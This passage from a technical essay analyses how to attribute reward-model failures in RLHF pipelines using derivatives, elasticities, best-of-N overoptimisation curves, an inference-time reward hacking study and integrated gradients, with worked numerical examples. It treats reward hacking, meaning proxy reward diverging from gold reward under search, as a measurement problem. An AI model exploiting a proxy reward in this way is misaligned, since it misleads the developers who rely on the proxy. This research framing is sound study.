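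None of these measures removes the dependence on the baseline. In the table of four baselines, the joint term for the same failure ranges from 0.076 to 0.734. But a developer who reports the baseline, the separate effects and the joint term shows how much of the failure a Shapley calculation would split by convention. With a baseline of N = 1 and s = 0, that is all of the failure, and with N = 50 and s = 0, it is about a tenth. For three causes, a complete account gives the seven effects and contrasts of a factorial design. Readers can calculate Shapley shares from those seven numbers, but not the reverse.

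## Local sensitivity: asking what a small change would do

The shares in the last three sections all come from comparing a failing system with a baseline or a population of other runs. A developer deciding what to change next can instead ask how a small change in each cause would affect the current system's outcome. The answers don't divide the failure into parts, but they don't depend on a distant baseline either.

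### Derivatives and elasticities

The local effect of a cause is a partial derivative: the change in the outcome per unit of change in that cause, for a very small change, with the other causes at their current settings. Its size depends on the units, which makes it hard to compare candidates with comparisons. The elasticity avoids this by using percentages. If x is the cause's current setting and Y the outcome,

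elasticity = (x/Y) × ∂Y/∂x,

which is the percentage change in the outcome for a 1% change in the cause.

In the noise example, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is a_N·s/(1 + s²)^(3/2). At N = 100 and s = 1 this is 0.89, so the elasticity with respect to s is 0.89/0.73, or 1.21. N is a whole number, but a_N rises smoothly enough to treat N as continuous. Near N = 100, 1% more candidates raises a_N by about 0.14%, and the loss is proportional to a_N, so its elasticity with respect to N is about 0.14.

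The two elasticities add up to 1.35; they need not add up to 1. There is also no joint term to divide, because the interaction between two small changes shrinks with the product of their sizes. Raising N by 10% adds 0.010 to the loss, and cutting s by 10% removes 0.091. The effect of doing both differs from the sum of these effects by only 0.001.

Local effects also depend less on the scale of measurement than shares do. A smooth, strictly increasing rescaling of the outcome multiplies every derivative at a given point by the same positive number, so their signs and ratios stay the same.

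### Choosing the outcome first

However, the loss is not a rescaling of gold reward, and a change that improves one can worsen the other. The table gives both for the system with N = 100 and s = 1.

| | Loss | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Current system | 0.73 | 1.77 |
| N halved | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| s halved | 0.26 | 2.24 |
| Elasticity with respect to N | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Elasticity with respect to s | 1.21 | −0.50 |

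Someone who blamed search for part of the loss might halve N, which would reduce both the loss and gold reward. The loss compares the system with a perfect reward model at the same N, and halving N lowers that standard from 2.51 to 2.25. Developers who want better outputs should therefore differentiate gold reward rather than the loss.

The derivative of gold reward can also differ between reward models when its level is the same. At N = 100, the noisy and exploitable reward models look equally good, but raising N by 10% adds 0.02 to gold reward with the noisy model and subtracts 0.04 with the exploitable one.

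(Elasticities of gold reward need some care, because the zero point of a preference-based score is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every score changes the elasticity but not the derivative. It is safer to report the number of points gained per 1% change in the cause.)

### Where more search stops helping

For the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, gold reward = A·d − B·d², the derivatives are

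with respect to d: A − 2B·d

with respect to B: −d².

Extra search helps until d = A/(2B), the peak of the curve, and hurts beyond it. Reducing B always helps, and it helps more the further the policy has moved. With A = 1 and B = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. The derivative with respect to d is +0.5 at d = 1 and −0.5 at d = 3, while the derivative with respect to B goes from −1 to −9 between the same two points.

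At the peak, the derivative with respect to search is zero. This means the developers have tuned search well for this reward model, not that search is unimportant.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the peak directly. Under best-of-N, the rank u of the chosen output's proxy score has density N·u^(N−1). If r(u) is the average gold reward at rank u, then the derivative of gold reward with respect to N is

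∫ r(u)·(1 + N·log u)·u^(N−1) du,

integrated from 0 to 1. Developers can score one set of the starting policy's outputs with both the proxy and a gold judge, then calculate this derivative for any N and find where it is zero. Khalaf and colleagues tried it with reward models of 44 million parameters, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where gold reward rose and then fell, they could locate the best N. The method does need gold scores, and for large N the result depends on a few top-ranked outputs.

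Their theorem about the shape of the curve is too strong, though. They claim that gold reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, for any bounded, non-negative gold reward. Suppose gold reward is 0 for the half of outputs with the lowest proxy scores, 1 for the next 49%, 0 for the next 0.99%, and 1 for the top 0.01%. Best-of-N then averages 0.49 at N = 1, 0.93 at N = 6, 0.06 at N = 500 and 0.99 at N = 50,000. The claim holds if r(u) changes direction at most once, as in the exploit example. Otherwise, a negative derivative shows that slightly more search would lower gold reward, but a large increase in search could still raise it.

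For the optimal KL-penalised policy, the derivative of average gold reward with respect to 1/β is the covariance, within each prompt, between gold and proxy reward among the policy's current outputs. Weakening the penalty slightly therefore raises average gold reward as long as the two scores still tend to rise together among those outputs. Developers can estimate this covariance by having a gold judge score a sample of current outputs, without training another policy.

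### When a cause has no local effect

If the scarcer of search and data limits the gain, as in the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived, the gain's derivative with respect to the other is zero. With σ = 1, p = 0.01, M = 300 comparisons and K = 8 nats, 1% more data raises the ceiling by about 0.004, while more search doesn't raise it at all. If M is 300,000 and K is 2 instead, more search raises the ceiling by about 0.5 per nat at first, and more data has no effect.

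The ceiling has a kink where K = log(1 + 2pM), because the limiting factor changes there. At the kink, reducing either factor lowers the ceiling, but increasing only one has no effect. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let K grow in step with log(pM), which keeps a system close to this kink. A well-balanced system can therefore seem impossible to improve when developers test one factor at a time, even though increasing both would help. They can detect this by increasing both slightly at the same time.

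Something similar happened in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and more data hardly helped. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. A developer with 500 comparisons who tested the effect of adding 50 would have wrongly concluded that data did not matter.

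Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider such zeros a defect of derivatives. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although x is responsible for the entire rise. Their objection is right if the aim is to explain the change from x = 0, but zero is the correct answer for someone deciding whether to increase x further.

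### Measuring a small change

Developers can estimate a derivative by training the system at its current settings, training it again with a small change to one cause, and dividing the difference in outcome by the size of the change. Changing the cause by the same amount in both directions gives a more accurate estimate if the relationship between cause and outcome is curved.

Random variation is the main difficulty. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared training recipes without checking how much one recipe's results varied, and so reported differences smaller than it could measure. Changing only the random seed, which set the initial values of some weights and the order of the data, produced variation between runs about twice as large as the sampling error that people usually report.

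Pairing the runs can help. The developers use the same seeds and prompts before and after the change and, for best-of-N, the same candidate outputs. *FlowCred* (2026) gives the general formula. If both versions have variance σ² and their results have correlation ρ, the average difference over n pairs has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n,

so a correlation of 0.9 cuts the required number of runs by a factor of ten. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found gains of this kind in an economic simulation with learning agents, but notes that pairing has no advantage when the correlation is close to zero. That could easily happen in RLHF if a small change early in training sends two runs in different directions. Even two identical runs may differ, because, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns, fixing the seed does not fix the result on graphics processors.

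The same guide recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the paired difference, then calculating how many pairs the full experiment needs. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% level requires about 8 × (standard deviation/Δ)² pairs. Ivison and colleagues reported two PPO runs for the same set-up, which suggest a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for the difference between independent runs. With that standard deviation, detecting an effect of 0.5 points would take about 8 pairs, and detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take about 200.

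A change can be too small as well as too large to estimate local sensitivity well. *A Gradient-Based Capacity Accreditation Framework in Resource Adequacy* (2026), a paper on electricity supply, describes this trade-off. A large change measures the average slope over a wide range instead of the local slope, while a small one produces a difference that is hard to distinguish from noise. If developers test changes in both directions and the noise is independent between runs, the best size for the change shrinks only with the sixth root of the number of runs, so halving it requires 64 times as many runs.

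Shared random numbers make smaller steps practical by reducing the number of samples needed. In a physics simulation with a step of 0.1, *Uncertainty quantification for generalized Langevin dynamics* (2016) reports that cutting the error tenfold takes 100 samples with shared random numbers and 10,000 without them. But *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) cautions that the estimates typically still get noisier as the step shrinks, and that overlooking this can produce spurious results.

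Developers also have to state whether they retrain the reward model after changing the search. Suppose that they freeze it, and that its noise level on the policy's outputs rises by e% for each 1% increase in N. At N = 100 and s = 1, the elasticity of gold reward with respect to N is then

0.14 − 0.50·e,

which is negative if e exceeds about 0.29. If retraining kept s constant, the same increase in search would be beneficial.

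To detect an interaction locally, developers can estimate a cross-derivative, which measures how one cause's derivative changes as another cause changes. The estimate is the interaction contrast for two small steps, divided by the product of the step sizes. In the noise example, the contrast for 10% steps is about an eighth of the effect of search alone. With independent runs, measuring the contrast to the same relative precision as that effect would take about 130 times as many repeats of each combination. The larger steps of a factorial experiment are usually a more practical way to look for interactions.

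### Choosing a repair

Developers can use derivatives to choose between changes once they know what each change costs. Suppose that the error variance s² in the noise example is proportional to 1/M, so that 1% more data cuts s by about 0.5%. At the current settings, this raises gold reward by 0.0044, while 1% more candidates raises it by 0.0025. If the extra data costs $500 and the extra candidates cost $200 over the system's lifetime, $1,000 buys a gain of about 0.009 from data or 0.013 from candidates. Spending the money on candidates is therefore better, even though 1% more data has a larger effect than 1% more candidates, and adding candidates increases the loss.

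Data acts through the reward model, but this isn't a problem here because the derivative for data includes its effect on s. The developers are deciding whether to buy data, so they don't need to divide credit between the data and s.

A larger reward model is another way to reduce error. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever combination of size and data produced them. If this is right, developers can compare a larger model with more data by the resources each needs to achieve the same reduction in validation loss.

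However, most repairs worth making are not small, and extrapolating a slope can badly misjudge their effects. In the noise example, extrapolating the slope of 0.89 gives a gain of 0.89 in gold reward from eliminating the noise, but the true gain is 0.73. The error is worse near a kink. With 300 comparisons and 2 nats of search, extrapolating the slope for data gives a 0.43 rise in the ceiling from doubling the dataset, but the actual rise is 0.03 because search soon becomes the limit.

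A large repair may also change the best setting for another part of the system. On the curve with A = 1 and B = 0.25, a system at the peak has a gold reward of 1. Halving B raises this to 1.5 if the search stays the same, and to 2 if the developers increase the search to the new peak at d = 4. The derivatives at the old settings don't capture this second gain, because the derivative with respect to search is zero at the old peak. Derivatives are therefore best used to choose which repairs to try. Developers can then build the most promising ones at full size, retune the search and measure the result.

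### Looking beyond the current settings

The best-known critics of local methods work on sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, argue that partial derivatives are a valid measure of sensitivity only for linear models. If the model is nonlinear or its inputs interact, a derivative changes from point to point. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that 42% failed to explore the possible inputs properly, often because the analysts changed one factor at a time.

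*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against changing one factor at a time. If the possible settings form a cube, an analyst who starts at the centre and changes one factor at a time never leaves the sphere that just fits inside it. With three factors, the sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten, it fills only 0.25%, so the analyst misses almost all of the space.

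This is a strong objection to using derivatives to explain a model's uncertainty over its whole range of inputs, which is the use Saltelli and colleagues address. They treat using sensitivities to improve an engineering design as a separate topic, and choosing the next change to a training pipeline is much closer to design improvement. But their warning applies to anyone who measures derivatives at one setting and publishes a general ranking of causes.

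Some methods measure local effects at many points instead of one. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) describes the Morris method, which screens out unimportant factors using few model runs. The analyst picks R random points within the plausible range, changes each factor in turn by a set amount, and divides the change in outcome by the size of the step. For d factors this takes R·(d + 1) runs, or 40 runs for three causes and ten points. A large average of these ratios across the points means the factor matters overall, while a large standard deviation means its effect is nonlinear or depends on other factors.

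Effects in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so analysts often average their absolute sizes as well. If d on the curve above is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 4, the derivative for search ranges from +1 to −1. Its average is 0, its average absolute size is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.58. An analyst who looked only at the average would miss that search is important and that its effect changes sign.

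The Morris method uses fairly large steps, so it can miss features narrower than a step, and it cannot tell which factors interact. Derivative-based global measures use true derivatives, usually averaging their squares over the whole range. If νᵢ is this average for a factor, and the factors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then the factor's total Sobol' index satisfies

Tᵢ ≤ νᵢ/(π²·Var(Y)).

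A small νᵢ therefore proves that a factor is unimportant within the range, but a large νᵢ doesn't prove that it is important. In the example with d between 0 and 4, search is the only factor, so its total index is 1, but the bound is about 6. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that for highly nonlinear models, νᵢ can rank factors very differently from their total indices. A version with second derivatives similarly bounds the importance of interactions. All these averages depend on the chosen range, much as shares of variance depend on the population.

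### Adding the derivatives up

It is possible to turn derivatives back into shares that sum to the whole difference from a baseline. The analyst draws a path from the baseline to the current settings and adds up each cause's small contributions along the way. With a straight path, the share of cause i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫ ∂Y/∂xᵢ dα,

where xᵢ′ is the baseline setting and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path. Economists know this as the Aumann–Shapley method of dividing costs. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced it to machine learning as integrated gradients, to explain a neural network's predictions. The shares add up exactly because the total change along a path is the sum of its small steps.

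We again have to choose a baseline. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) calls this choice an open research question, even for images, where people commonly use a black picture. We also have to choose a path. A path that changes one cause completely before the next gives a stepwise account, and averaging over all such paths gives Shapley shares.

Even "straight" has no single meaning, because a path that is straight in one unit of measurement can be curved in another. Take the noise example with a baseline of N = 1 and s = 0, and let a_N rise in a straight line. If s also rises in a straight line, search gets 41% of the loss. If the error variance s² does so instead, search gets 59%, because more noise is already present while the search is increasing. The Shapley share is 50% either way. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) shows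 that symmetry and invariance to affine rescaling, such as a change from metres to feet, single out the straight path among paths that never turn back. Squaring is not an affine rescaling. (The paper also notes that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique.)

Integrated gradients can seem more sensible than Shapley shares when the output is the minimum of its inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the minimum of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and current values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input equal to 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline, whereas Shapley shares split the credit equally. They call the preference between the two answers somewhat subjective.

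Changing the units can reverse even this clear result, with the same system, baseline and formula for the ceiling. With M = 300 and K = 2, the ceiling on the gain is 1.97, starting from zero search and zero data. If K and log(1 + 2pM) both rise linearly, data limits the gain along the whole path and gets 100% of the credit. If K and M rise linearly instead, search limits the gain for the first 95% of the path and gets 99% of the credit.

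Shares that sum to the total are also unreliable guides to small changes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods whose shares sum to the difference from the baseline and that treat each input separately when effects are additive. These include integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. For moderately flexible models, any share is compatible with any behaviour near the current point, so someone who knows only the share cannot be sure of doing better than guessing whether increasing the input would raise or lower the output. The derivative gives the right answer for small enough changes.

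The curve with A = 1 and B = 0.25 shows how this can happen. At d = 3, gold reward is 0.75 higher than without search. Search is the only cause that has changed, so any complete method gives it a share of +0.75. But the derivative at that point is −0.5, so slightly less search would increase gold reward.

In experiments with neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing at predicting the effect of changing an input by up to 10% of its range. Derivatives and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images. They recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model repeatedly with changed inputs. In a reward-model pipeline, each query may require another training run, so developers can test only a few changes this way.
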